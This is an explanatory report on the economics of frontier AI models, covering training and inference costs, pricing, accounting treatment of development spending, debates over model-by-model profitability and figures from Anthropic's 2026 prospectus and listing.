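# The unit economics of frontier AI models and their effect on the race between labs

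## What a frontier model costs and how it earns money

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system that is at or near the best available at its release. Most are large language models, which take in text, and often images, and produce text, computer code or commands to other software. People in the field call the companies that build these models "labs". Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes the GPT models and the chatbot ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also has a lab, and China has several more.

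The unit economics of a frontier model are the costs and revenues of that one model. They differ from the lab's annual accounts, which combine income from the model on sale with spending on the next one. OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026), but those totals are not enough to tell whether any of its models earned back its costs. That requires tracking a single model's costs and revenue from the first experiments until customers stop using it.

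### Building the model

Researchers start by training many small models to find out which data mixtures, designs and training methods are worth trying at full scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing and finances, notes that people often call these trials "derisking runs". The lab also buys or collects text, pays people to write and grade examples, and uses existing models to generate synthetic data. Some training runs fail, and some models that finish training are never released to customers.

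The final training run comes next. It begins with a long stage called pre-training, in which a computer adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) a little at a time to improve its predictions of text, using a very large quantity of it. In post-training, the lab refines the model with worked examples and with reinforcement learning, a method of trial, error and reward. The result is a model version, a fixed set of weights that the lab can release on one date under one name.

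Outsiders can estimate the cost of a final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, divide the number of operations in the run by the number a chip performs in an hour in practice, then multiply by the hourly price of a chip. For example, a hypothetical run of 10²⁶ operations, on chips that peak at 10¹⁵ operations a second but achieve 30 percent of that in practice, would need about 93 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $185 million, and 100,000 chips would finish it in about five and a half weeks.

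That figure is what people usually mean by "the cost of training", but it greatly understates what the model cost. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs, the ones that produced released models, made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, the last two being smaller Chinese companies. Three companies are a small sample, and the estimates have wide error bars. Still, the companies differ greatly in size and business model, and each spent most of its research computing money on something other than final runs. These shares imply that research computing as a whole cost about four to ten times as much as the final runs.

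The size of a model's final training run is partly a commercial decision. Epoch AI argued that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, used less compute in its final run than the earlier GPT-4.5, although its development probably took more compute in total, including experiments. A larger run would have taken longer, and OpenAI, under strong market pressure, likely chose not to wait.

Development cost is everything a lab spends to create a model: the final training run, experiments, failed runs, data and research staff. Much of the researchers' pay is in company stock. The lab incurs nearly all of this cost before the first customer pays anything, and it can't recover any of it if the model disappoints.

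### Selling it

Once the model is on sale, running it to answer requests adds a different cost, called inference cost. This cost rises with use because each answer occupies expensive chips for a few seconds or, on a long task, for hours.

The most direct way to charge for that use is by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. Software developers connect their programs to the model through an interface called an API, and the lab bills them for the tokens they send and receive. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version, as Franzen reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). A developer who sends a 10,000-token report and gets back a 1,000-token summary pays 12 cents, compared with 15 cents on the older version. Customers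 can pay double to get answers up to two and a half times as fast. The new price was 20 percent below that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*.

Pay-per-use matters most to labs that sell mainly to businesses. It brought in roughly 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). Its weakness is that customers can easily reduce their spending. Many of Anthropic's contracts let them cut back or leave at short notice, and the company has been offering discounted token prices to those who commit to a minimum spend over several years.

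Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, which gives the lab steady revenue but leaves it with the risk of heavy use. On a $20 plan, the lab gains $15 from a customer who uses $5 of computing and loses $10 on one who uses $30. Labs manage this risk by limiting use and offering more expensive plans for heavy users.

Free users consume computing and pay nothing, but they are worth having because some later subscribe and because a free service is a form of advertising. Drawing on press reports, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimate in *Can AI companies become profitable?* that free users accounted for 40 to 50 percent of OpenAI's inference spending in 2025. OpenAI has since begun to earn money from them by showing ads. In *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), it lists ads as a source of revenue next to consumer subscriptions, enterprise products and its API, and says they help keep ChatGPT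 free for more than a billion weekly users, most of whom would otherwise bring in no money.

Eventually a rival or the same lab releases a better model, and customers switch to it. A developer using an API may only need to change the model's name in a program and check that everything still works. The lab may keep selling the old model for a while, to fewer and fewer users. GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model for about four months before a successor replaced it.

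### One invented model

Suppose a lab spends $1 billion to develop a model. It sells the model for twelve months, earns $2 billion in revenue at an even pace, and spends $0.8 billion on inference, including inference for free users.

Gross profit is revenue minus the direct cost of serving customers, which is mostly inference. For this model it is $1.2 billion. Gross margin is gross profit as a share of revenue, here 60 percent. Lifecycle profit is gross profit over the model's whole commercial life minus its development cost, here $0.2 billion. Payback is the point at which accumulated gross profit equals development cost. This model earns $0.1 billion of gross profit a month, so it reaches payback at the end of the tenth month and earns its lifecycle profit in the last two months.

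If a rival releases something better after eight months, the model's life shrinks by a third, and its revenue and inference cost shrink with it. The development cost stays the same because the lab has already spent the money.

| Billions of dollars | Twelve months on sale | Eight months on sale |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| Inference cost | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Gross profit | 1.20 | 0.80 |
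| Gross margin | 60% | 60% |
| Development cost | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Lifecycle profit | 0.20 | −0.20 |

The model now loses $0.2 billion and never reaches payback, although its gross margin is unchanged. A lab can therefore truthfully report a 60% gross margin and still lose money on the model. An investor who knows the margin but not how long the model's life cycle lasts cannot tell which column applies.

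Gross margin also depends on how a lab accounts for the cost of serving free users. If $0.3 billion of the $0.8 billion goes to serving them and the lab counts it as marketing, its direct cost of serving customers falls to $0.5 billion and its gross margin rises from 60 to 75 percent, though its total spending is the same. Sevilla and colleagues suspect that one reported figure for OpenAI's 2025 sales and marketing spending included computing for free users, because it was otherwise hard to reconcile with the previous year's figure.

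Suppose the lab also spends $0.3 billion over the twelve months on sales staff, lawyers, offices and the engineers who keep the service running. Operating margin, the share of revenue left after all running costs, is then 45 percent if development cost is excluded and minus 5 percent if it is included. The model's lifecycle profit is still $0.2 billion, because that measure subtracts only development cost from gross profit. Sevilla and colleagues defend the use of gross margin for a fast-growing company, because spending on sales and marketing usually grows more slowly than revenue. That seems reasonable for a young firm, but it means a model can earn a lifecycle profit while the company makes a loss.

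Lifecycle profit can also understate a model's value. Some of the research behind a model is reused in its successors, and a strong release attracts customers and investors who stay for the next one. A model that loses $0.2 billion on its own sales may therefore have been worth building.

### Why this is not ordinary software

Software companies also spend heavily before they sell anything, but serving one more customer then costs them little. Gross margins of 60 to 80 percent are therefore typical in the industry, and a successful program can sell for many years with gradual improvements. A frontier model also has a large fixed cost, but every use adds a real cost, and its developer has only a short time to recover the money. Sevilla and colleagues compare it to infrastructure that depreciates rapidly.

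Each of these features makes the others more damaging, and the invented model would look profitable if either its high cost per use or its short life were removed. If it cost only 5 percent of its revenue to serve, as a conventional program might, it would reach payback in a little over six months and make a profit of about $0.27 billion by the time the rival arrived after eight months. If it kept its inference cost but stayed on sale for three years at the same pace, it would earn $3.6 billion of gross profit on the same $1 billion development cost.

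The cost per use also makes price cuts harder to recover from. Suppose the lab lowers its price by 20 percent while each token costs as much to serve as before. For every dollar of sales at the old price, it now takes in 80 cents and still spends 40 cents on serving. It keeps 40 cents instead of 60, so it needs 50 percent more use to earn the same gross profit. A software firm with serving costs of 5 percent would need only about 27 percent more. Cheaper inference can improve the lab's profit, and so can growth. Twice the use at the old price and unit cost would raise lifecycle profit from $0.2 billion to $1.4 billion, which gives the lab a strong reason to seek volume.

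A race is a competition in which a lab gains simply by being earlier or ahead, so each lab's speed depends on how fast its rivals move. If a rival's release can stop a model from making money before it has earned back its cost, a lab may have reason to hurry its own releases, and less money and time for anything that delays them, including safety testing.

### Stand-alone labs and labs inside large companies

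Labs spend money on developing a model long before it earns revenue, so they need upfront funding, and the sources of that funding differ greatly between labs.

Anthropic and OpenAI are stand-alone labs, meaning that AI products are their business and they must raise outside money to cover any costs their sales do not. Anthropic had raised about $141 billion by October 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). On October 26 it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company submits before it sells shares to the public. Stand-alone labs have also rented most of their computing from larger companies. They reserve it years ahead through compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for future capacity, often whether or not the lab uses it. About 70 percent of Anthropic's commitments, by value, are non-cancellable, according to *Anthropic's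 S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Such contracts fix a lab's costs for years, even though many of its customers can leave.

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta's lab is part of Meta. These integrated labs can draw on the profits of long-established advertising businesses and use data centres their parents own. Their models can also earn money indirectly by improving a search engine or an advertising system, though it is very hard for outsiders to separate that income from the rest. An integrated lab can therefore survive a run of unprofitable models that would force a stand-alone lab to seek more money from investors. However, the parents' money is limited. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle is on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter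 of 2026.

The two kinds of lab also do business with each other. Google supplies computing to Anthropic, whose Claude competes with Google's own Gemini. SpaceX, which has built large data centres, rents capacity to both of them, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic has also begun to buy some chips outright. Smaller labs have far less computing, however they obtain it. In another Epoch AI comparison, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in a single year as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A lab needs that computing for experiments, training and serving customers at the same time.

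## How development costs should be counted

Suppose a lab spends $1 billion developing a model this year and sells it next year. Its accounts can show the $1 billion as a cost this year, next year, or a little at a time. The choice can turn a reported loss into a reported profit without changing how much cash the lab has.

If a lab expenses its development costs, it subtracts them all from profit in the period when it spends the money. If it capitalises them, it records the model as an asset, as it would a building, and subtracts the cost gradually over the years it expects the model to generate revenue. Accountants call this gradual charge amortisation when the asset is software and depreciation when it is a machine.

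### What the rules allow

Under the US accounting standard ASC 730, companies expense research and development costs as they incur them. Software has separate rules, which depend on how customers get the product. Deloitte's *Accounting for the Development of Generative AI Software Products* (2024) treats a generative model as a form of software. If customers can only use the model over the internet, as with ChatGPT or an API, the lab follows ASC 350-40, the standard for internal-use software. If they receive a copy to run themselves, ASC 985-20 applies, and the lab expenses its costs until it has resolved the high-risk technical problems, typically towards the end of development.

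The older text of ASC 350-40 divides a software project into three stages. In the first, while a company is still choosing between projects or settling what the software must do, it expenses its costs. In the second, it must capitalise the cost of building the software, as Deloitte points out. Once the software is in use, the company goes back to expensing. Deloitte expected the first stage to last longer for many AI projects than for other software, because serious technical problems stay unsolved for longer.

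The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes the US rules, dropped the stages in September 2025. KPMG's *Accounting for internal-use software costs* (2025) explains that a company will start capitalising when its managers have committed the money and it is probable that they will complete the software and use it as intended. Completion does not count as probable while the software has novel or unproven features that coding and testing have not settled, or while its main performance requirements may still change substantially. Companies must apply the new test in financial years that begin after 15 December 2027 and may adopt it earlier.

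A frontier model fits this test badly. A lab expects a large training run to produce a better model, but it finds out how good the model is from tests during and after training. Until then the model's most valuable features are unproven, which gives an auditor good grounds for expensing nearly everything. A lab repeating a familiar method at a slightly larger scale could argue the opposite, and KPMG warns that companies may reach different judgements in similar circumstances. The board also declined to define a "software project". KPMG asks whether one piece of work can succeed without the others, and a pre-training run probably can't, because its commercial value depends on the post-training that follows.

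KPMG's *Software data costs* (2026) explains that a company expenses training data it generates or licenses solely for one research project, if the data has no other future use. The accounting firm Crowe says that data bought for an AI research programme counts as a research purchase whether or not the programme produces a working model. Data that a lab can use in other projects may qualify as an asset, so two labs that buy similar collections could report different costs.

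Companies in most other countries follow international standards, and the relevant one is IAS 38. Under it, a company always expenses research. It must capitalise development costs once it can show how the asset will earn money, that finishing it is technically feasible, that it has the intention and resources to finish it, that it can use or sell it, and that it can measure the cost reliably. A company that cannot separate research from development treats the whole project as research. A company also cannot later capitalise a cost it has already expensed. The wording differs from the American text, but a lab that doesn't know whether a training run will produce a better model faces much the same obstacle under both.

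The invented model from earlier cost $1 billion to develop and earned $1.2 billion of gross profit in twelve months on sale. Suppose the lab develops it in year 1 and sells it throughout year 2. Its profit after inference and development cost then depends on the treatment:

| Billions of dollars | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expense everything | −1.00 | 1.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
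| Capitalise everything, one-year life | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Capitalise everything, three-year life | 0.00 | 0.87 | −0.67 | 0.20 |
| Capitalise a $0.2 billion final run only | −0.80 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

In the three-year case, the lab overestimated the model's life. It charged only a third of the cost against year 2, reported a very good year, and had to write off the other two-thirds when customers left. Final training runs are a minority of research computing at the companies for which estimates exist, so even a lab that capitalised an entire final run would expense most of what it spent on development.

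A major advantage of expensing is that nobody has to guess how long a model will last, but it deducts the cost of developing the next model from each year's sales of the current one.

### Profitable models inside a loss-making company

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, based an argument on that mismatch in two interviews in the summer of 2025. He spoke with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025) and with John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, on the podcast Cheeky Pint.

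In Amodei's illustration, a lab trains a model for $100 million in 2023, and the model brings in $200 million in 2024. The lab also trains a second model in 2024 for $1 billion. That model brings in $2 billion in 2025, while the lab spends $10 billion on a third. The company loses more every year, but each released model has returned twice what it cost. Amodei suggested thinking of each model as a separate company.

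The arithmetic is easy to make general. Let the model now on sale have cost *C* to develop, and let it return *m* times that in gross profit. Let the next model cost *g* times as much as the current one. Then:

- the current model's lifecycle profit is *mC* − *C*, or (*m* − 1)*C*;
- the company's result for the year is *mC* − *gC*, or (*m* − *g*)*C*.

A model makes money if *m* is above 1. The company makes money only if *m* is above *g*. Whenever *m* lies between 1 and *g*, every model is profitable and the company still loses money each year. In Amodei's illustration *m* is 2 and *g* is 10, so the annual loss is eight times the cost of the model on sale. The last row below adds a year in which *g* falls to 1:

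| Billions of dollars | Gross profit from the model on sale | Cost of the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 2024 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.8 |
| 2025 | 2 | 10 | −8 |
| 2026, if *g* falls to 1 | 20 | 10 | +10 |

One year of level spending more than repays all the earlier losses. The algebra is sound, and it shows that a lab's annual loss doesn't prove its models are unprofitable. But it isn't evidence that *m* is above 1 at any real lab. Amodei told Kantrowitz that the numbers were not Anthropic's. When Collison suggested that models were paying back in nine to twelve months, Amodei declined to make any specific claim and said only that the business looked "very viable" model by model.

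Amodei's illustration also overstates profit, because it uses revenue where the formula needs gross profit. He acknowledged the cost of inference but left it out for simplicity. A model whose revenue is twice its development cost breaks even only if its gross margin is at least 50 percent. At 60 percent, *m* falls from 2 to 1.2, and most of the profit disappears. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in early 2026, Amodei gave a fuller example, again with made-up figures. A model that costs $1 billion to develop brings in $4 billion in revenue and costs $1 billion to serve, so *m* is 3 and the model makes a profit of $2 billion, while the lab spends $10 billion on its successor.

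An outsider who sees only the company's totals cannot work out *m*. Suppose a lab reports $2 billion of gross profit and $10 billion of development spending, for a loss of $8 billion. The model on sale could have cost $1 billion to develop and returned twice that, or it could have cost $8 billion and returned only a quarter of it, in which case the lab is in serious trouble.

If costs rise tenfold, gross profit must also rise tenfold for *m* to stay the same. Dubach points out in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* that Amodei's case depends on customers valuing each improvement enough to pay for it. Amodei expects that they will, arguing that a drug company might pay about ten times as much for a model with the ability of a good PhD student as for one at the level of a good undergraduate. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold in 2024, from $100 million to $1 billion, which is encouraging but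 is weak evidence about *m* without the cost of the models that earned it.

Because each model in the illustration costs so much more than the last, earlier successes offer little protection if the latest one fails. If the lab sold its three models and then stopped, it would have spent $11.1 billion in all and brought in $2.2 billion from the first two, so the $10 billion model would have to earn at least $8.9 billion of gross profit for the programme to break even. Amodei acknowledged that the models might stop improving and leave the industry with a large one-time loss. In July 2025 he put the chance of improvement stopping within two years at 20 or 25 percent.

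Amodei hopes instead that spending on each new model will level off while the models keep earning. He told Patel that the industry's computing was growing about threefold a year, which no economy could match for long, and that each extra dollar spent on training buys less improvement than the one before. In the steady state he sketched, a lab spends $100 billion a year on computing, split evenly between training and inference. The inference spending supports $150 billion of revenue, leaving the lab a profit of $50 billion a year. In the notation above, *m* is 2 and *g* is 1.

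In that sketch, development costs can also include computing that the lab had hoped to sell. Labs reserve computing before they know how much customers will want, and Amodei said that whatever customers don't use goes to research. If demand filled only $30 billion of the inference capacity, revenue would fall to $90 billion and the lab would lose $10 billion, while its research computing rose from $50 billion to $70 billion. The lab would count the extra $20 billion as a development cost, though it hadn't chosen to spend that much on research. The extra computing may still produce a better model.

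### Research that belongs to no single model

Counting model by model requires a cost for each model, but much of a lab's research can't be clearly assigned to one. When Sevilla and colleagues tried to work out what GPT-5 had cost, they could not say whether to include failed experiments that changed nothing, or work on OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, o1 and o3, which presumably contributed to GPT-5. They settled for an illustrative figure, OpenAI's research spending over the four months before GPT-5's release.

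The choice of which development costs to count can turn a model's profit into a loss. Suppose a lab spends $0.2 billion on the final run of a model it releases, $0.1 billion on a model it abandons, and $0.7 billion on shared research. The released model earns $0.6 billion of gross profit. Subtracting only the cost of its final run leaves a profit of $0.4 billion. Subtracting the cost of the abandoned model and half of the shared research as well gives a loss of $0.05 billion, and subtracting all the costs gives a loss of $0.4 billion.

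Oil companies face a similar problem with dry wells, and US rules let them either expense the dry wells or add them to the cost of the productive ones. For a lab, leaving out failed experiments is hard to defend, because it could not have known in advance which ones would fail and would not have found the successful design without running some of them. A claim that every model is profitable can be checked by adding up the lifecycle profits of all the models. The sum should equal the lab's total gross profit minus all its development spending, apart from spending on models it has not yet released. If the sum is higher, the calculation omits some development costs.

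Defenders of the labs reply that research for one model also benefits later ones. Sevilla and colleagues accept that this is probably true of the research behind GPT-5, in which case charging all of it to GPT-5 overstates that model's cost. That seems right, but then the later models' costs must include the share removed from GPT-5's, and GPT-5's cost must include a share of the earlier research it drew on.

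Suppose half of each model's development cost benefits its successor. If costs rise tenfold with each model, a model that cost $1 billion passes on $0.5 billion of that to its successor and takes on only $0.05 billion from its $0.1 billion predecessor. Its fair cost is therefore $0.55 billion. If it earned $0.8 billion of gross profit, a loss of $0.2 billion becomes a profit of $0.25 billion. Once costs level off, each model takes on as much as it passes on, so the fair cost returns to $1 billion and the model makes a loss again. Carry-over is therefore a good reason to excuse losses at a fast-growing lab, but not at a mature one. Some of the research also reaches rivals. Patel remarked that few technologies spread as fast as improvements in AI algorithms.

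### Growth or upkeep

Patel's main objection to Amodei was that training the next model is part of running a frontier lab. Patel said a lab that stopped training new models would make a profit for perhaps two months, then lose its margins because it no longer had the best model. On this view, the cost of training the next model should count against the lab's current profits rather than be treated as an investment in a separate venture.

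Amodei has given different answers on whether a lab could stop developing new models and stay in business. He told Kantrowitz in 2025 that a company that stopped investing in its next model would probably have a viable business with its existing ones. Kantrowitz asked what would happen if free, openly published models then caught up, and Amodei replied that these still cost money to run and that what matters is whether a rival's model is better. Less than a year later, he told Patel that a lab cannot just serve its current models, because it would fall behind and lose its demand. Both statements can be true if the first describes every lab stopping at once, in which case each might do well with its existing models, and the second describes one lab stopping alone and losing its customers.

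Analysts of railways and factories deal with this by separating the spending that maintains a business from the spending that enlarges it. The same can be done here. Let *u* be what a lab must spend on its next model merely to keep its present gross profit, as a multiple of the current model's cost. The profit it could sustain is then (*m* − *u*)*C*. With *m* at 2:

- if *u* is 1, the lab's sustainable profit equals the cost of one model, which is also what Amodei's count gives;
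- if *u* is 2, the lab only breaks even, however profitable each model looks;
- if *u* is 10, because the lab must match rivals who are spending ten times more, all of its spending is upkeep and the reported loss is the true one.

The disagreement is about the size of *u*, which is very hard to observe because a lab that spends ten times as much never learns what would have happened had it spent less. Better chips and methods lower *u*, because a lab could usually reproduce last year's model for less than it first cost. Competition raises it, because customers compare a lab's model with the newest alternative. Evidence on how quickly customers leave older models suggests that upkeep is a large share. Mowshowitz, summarising Anthropic's prospectus, reads the company as claiming that it will lose to rivals unless it gets AI to speed up its own development. A company has reasons to stress both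 dangers and ambitious plans in a prospectus, so the claim is not a measurement, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a lab could stop developing new models and collect profits from its existing ones.

US accountants already make a similar distinction on a small scale. Deloitte advises that if new data and training only preserve an AI product's existing features, a company should expense them as maintenance. Applying that advice to a new frontier model would be a stretch, since the model does more than its predecessor. Economically, though, a better model that merely stops customers from leaving serves the same purpose as maintenance.

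Amodei replied to Patel that training costs will eventually level off. At that point *g* and *u* should both be close to 1, and the model-by-model count will give the same result as the company's accounts. Until then, *u* depends largely on what the other labs do. If all the labs slowed their spending together, upkeep would cost each of them less, but no lab can achieve this by slowing alone.

### Choices that move the margin

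The value of *m* depends on gross profit, and labs also have some freedom in how they calculate that. Their largest choice is how to classify the cost of computing for free users. From OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $13.1 billion and a reported gross margin of 33 percent, Sevilla and colleagues infer that it spent about $8.8 billion on inference. They cite press reports that only about $4.5 billion of inference spending went to paying customers. If OpenAI had counted the rest as a sales cost, its gross margin would have been about 66 percent. Counting free use as a sales cost is harder to justify now that free users see ads, because computing that produces ad revenue is a direct cost of that revenue. A calculation of whether a model repaid its development cost should subtract the cost of serving free users, however the lab classifies it.

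Labs also sell through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which keep part of what customers pay. US accounting rules allow a lab to book the full price as revenue if it regards itself as the seller and the cloud company as its distributor, or only its own share if it regards the cloud company as the seller. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) reports that Anthropic books the full price and lists the partners' share under sales and marketing, whereas OpenAI books only its share of sales through Microsoft, roughly 20%.

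The method affects margins as well as reported revenue. Suppose customers spend $100 million through a partner that keeps $20 million, and the lab pays $40 million for inference. The lab is left with $40 million under either method. If it books the full price, its gross margin is 60 percent and its operating margin, after the partner's share, is 40 percent. If it books only its own share, revenue is $80 million and both margins are 50 percent.

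A single lab's headline revenue figure can also change a lot. In October 2026 OpenAI told investors that its run-rate revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a year, was $50 billion rather than the $70 billion it had indicated for September (The Irish Times, *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication*, 2026). *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) also put the figure at $50 billion. Anyone comparing the two labs' revenue first has to check which sales each figure includes.

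Revenue sharing is harder to classify. OpenAI reportedly owes Microsoft about 20 percent of its revenue, though neither company has confirmed the rate, and Microsoft passes some revenue back. Sevilla and colleagues note that accounting rules would normally place this payment in the cost of revenue, but they left it out of their margins because they regard it as a division of profit between OpenAI and an investor. For the invented model, with its $2 billion of revenue, a 20 percent share would take $0.4 billion, cut the gross margin from 60 to 40 percent and turn a lifecycle profit of $0.2 billion into a loss of $0.2 billion. Leaving the payment out makes sense when assessing whether frontier models create more value than they cost, but less sense when assessing whether the lab can pay for its next model, since the lab can't spend money it has paid to Microsoft.

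Microsoft is both an investor in OpenAI and its main supplier of computing. Cape Fear Advisors reports in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that about 81 percent of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025 went to Microsoft. An investor that is also a supplier can take part of its return through the price of computing, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of a low gross margin comes from expensive inference and how much from the terms of the investment.

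Stock pay is a cost even though it involves no cash, because it dilutes existing owners and the lab would otherwise have to offer higher salaries. Companies often leave it out of the "adjusted" profits they announce. OpenAI awarded about $6 billion of stock in 2025. Sevilla and colleagues assigned 40 percent of it to running models and the rest to research, copying the split of computing, but they note that staff may not divide the same way. If the right figure were 20 percent, $1.2 billion would move from running costs to development. OpenAI's operating margin before development cost would be about nine percentage points higher for the year, and it would have to recover $1.2 billion more from its models.

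### How long the chips last

A company that owns its chips must also decide how many years to spread their cost over. If it buys $6 billion of servers and depreciates them evenly over six years, it reports a cost of $1 billion a year. The annual cost rises to $1.2 billion over five years and $2 billion over three. Depreciation on chips that serve customers lowers the gross margin, while depreciation on chips that train models adds to development cost.

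The large cloud companies mostly estimate the useful life of their servers at five or six years, having lengthened their estimates in the early 2020s, but they do not all agree on how AI affects it. At the start of 2025, Meta lengthened its estimate for most servers to five and a half years, while Amazon shortened its estimate for some servers from six years to five, citing the fast pace of AI development.

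In November 2025, the investor Michael Burry, known for betting against the US mortgage market before 2008, criticized the longer depreciation periods. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, releases a new generation every two or three years, and Burry estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers' estimates of four to six years matched how long they use the chips, and that its A100, released in 2020, was still heavily used.

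When a new generation of chips arrives, owners can move older ones from training to inference or to simpler jobs, and it pays to keep them as long as they earn more than their electricity and floor space cost. Burry's estimate of a two- or three-year useful life therefore seems too short, at least while computing is scarce. But equal yearly charges can mislead even if the chips do last six years. If the rent a chip can earn falls by 30 percent a year, the chip will collect about three-quarters of its six-year income in its first three years, while the accounts charge only half of its cost. Profits then look too high early on and too low later. An industry that keeps buying more chips always has a large share of them in their early years, so its total profits look too high.

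Labs that rent their computing do not make this estimate themselves, because a contract fixes what they pay, but they still depend on it indirectly. If cloud companies have set rents assuming that chips last six years, and the chips earn well for only four, the cloud companies have been undercharging. An unintended discount would then have raised the labs' margins, and the cloud companies would try to recover it when the contracts came up for renewal.

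## What the labs' published accounts show

Until the autumn of 2026, anyone studying a leading American lab's finances had to rely on leaks and other companies' accounts. Cape Fear Advisors counted 999 filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission between January and mid-July of that year that named Anthropic, none of which Anthropic had written. Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October contained the first full set of accounts that either of the two large stand-alone labs had published.

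That version stopped at the end of June. Anthropic amended it on 2 November to add the third quarter. On 10 November Anthropic (2026) announced the terms of the sale, 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The final price was $83. The shares opened on the Nasdaq on 19 November at $111.50 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*) and closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The sale raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The third quarter is still the latest in the accounts. The annual figures for 2025 and earlier have been audited, but the 2026 figures have not, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

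### Anthropic, quarter by quarter

Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and slightly more than that in the first quarter of 2026. It more than doubled in the second quarter and grew by 47 percent in the third.

| Billions of dollars, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.731 | 11.555 | 16.956 | 33.242 |
| Compute and infrastructure expense | 3.39 | 5.56 | 9.863 | 18.808 |
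| Other operating expenses | 3.01 | 5.02 | 7.66 | 15.69 |
| Operating profit | −1.667 | 0.974 | −0.567 | −1.260 |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | 1.40 | 2.08 | 1.72 | 1.77 |

The compute figures for the first two quarters are derived from the half-year total in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), divided using Anthropic's own ratio of 2.08 for the second quarter. The third-quarter and nine-month figures come from Sacra's company profile *Anthropic*. "Other operating expenses" is the remainder, which includes staff, sales and the cloud partners' share of revenue.

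Anthropic calls its revenue per dollar spent on compute "compute efficiency". The ratio was 0.58 in the first nine months of 2025 and, on Tully's figures, still just under 0.70 in the last quarter. It then doubled in a single quarter.

The ratio rose so quickly because revenue can jump within weeks, while compute expense follows contracts that Anthropic usually signs 12 to 18 months ahead. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) compares this to an airline leasing aircraft, which pays for each plane from the day it arrives, however many seats are full. In the second quarter, revenue rose by 144 percent and compute expense by only 64 percent, because new customers were using capacity that Anthropic had already contracted for.

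By the third quarter, Anthropic was short of computing capacity. If the lead time is 12 to 18 months, it would have ordered that quarter's capacity before the end of September 2025, when it was earning at most $1.4 billion a quarter. Few companies would have ordered enough for a twelvefold increase in revenue. Anthropic made up some of the shortfall with $5.0 billion of computing on short-term contracts, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals. Its compute expense rose by 77 percent, much faster than its revenue.

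Anthropic didn't say how much more short-term computing costs than computing under multi-year contracts. As a rough calculation, if it cost 50 percent more, the same capacity would have cost $3.3 billion under multi-year contracts, and revenue per dollar of compute would have been 2.07, almost the same as in the second quarter. If it cost 25 percent more, the ratio would have been 1.91. Expensive short-term rentals could therefore explain most of the fall in the ratio, though the second quarter may have included some too. Cape Fear Advisors found that SpaceX's prospectus lists a contract to supply Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, which either side can end on 90 days' notice. It isn't clear whether Anthropic counts that contract as short-term, but at the full rate it would account for more than a third of the quarter's compute expense.

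Anthropic also cut its prices. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that lower-priced new model versions and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Adding that back raises the ratio only from 1.72 to 1.78, and even that overstates the effect, because customers would have bought less at the old prices. Mowshowitz thinks growth slowed partly because Anthropic's models had lost ground to OpenAI's in practical quality, and also mentions claims of a seasonal dip, but one quarter of data isn't enough to separate those explanations.

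### Operating profit and "adjusted" profit

The second quarter was Anthropic's only profitable one of the past seven, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Anthropic went from a $974 million operating profit in that quarter to a $567 million loss in the third, largely because of a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations with company shares. Without the charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or just over 8 percent of revenue. That margin is about the same as in the second quarter, assuming the second quarter had no large charge of the same kind.

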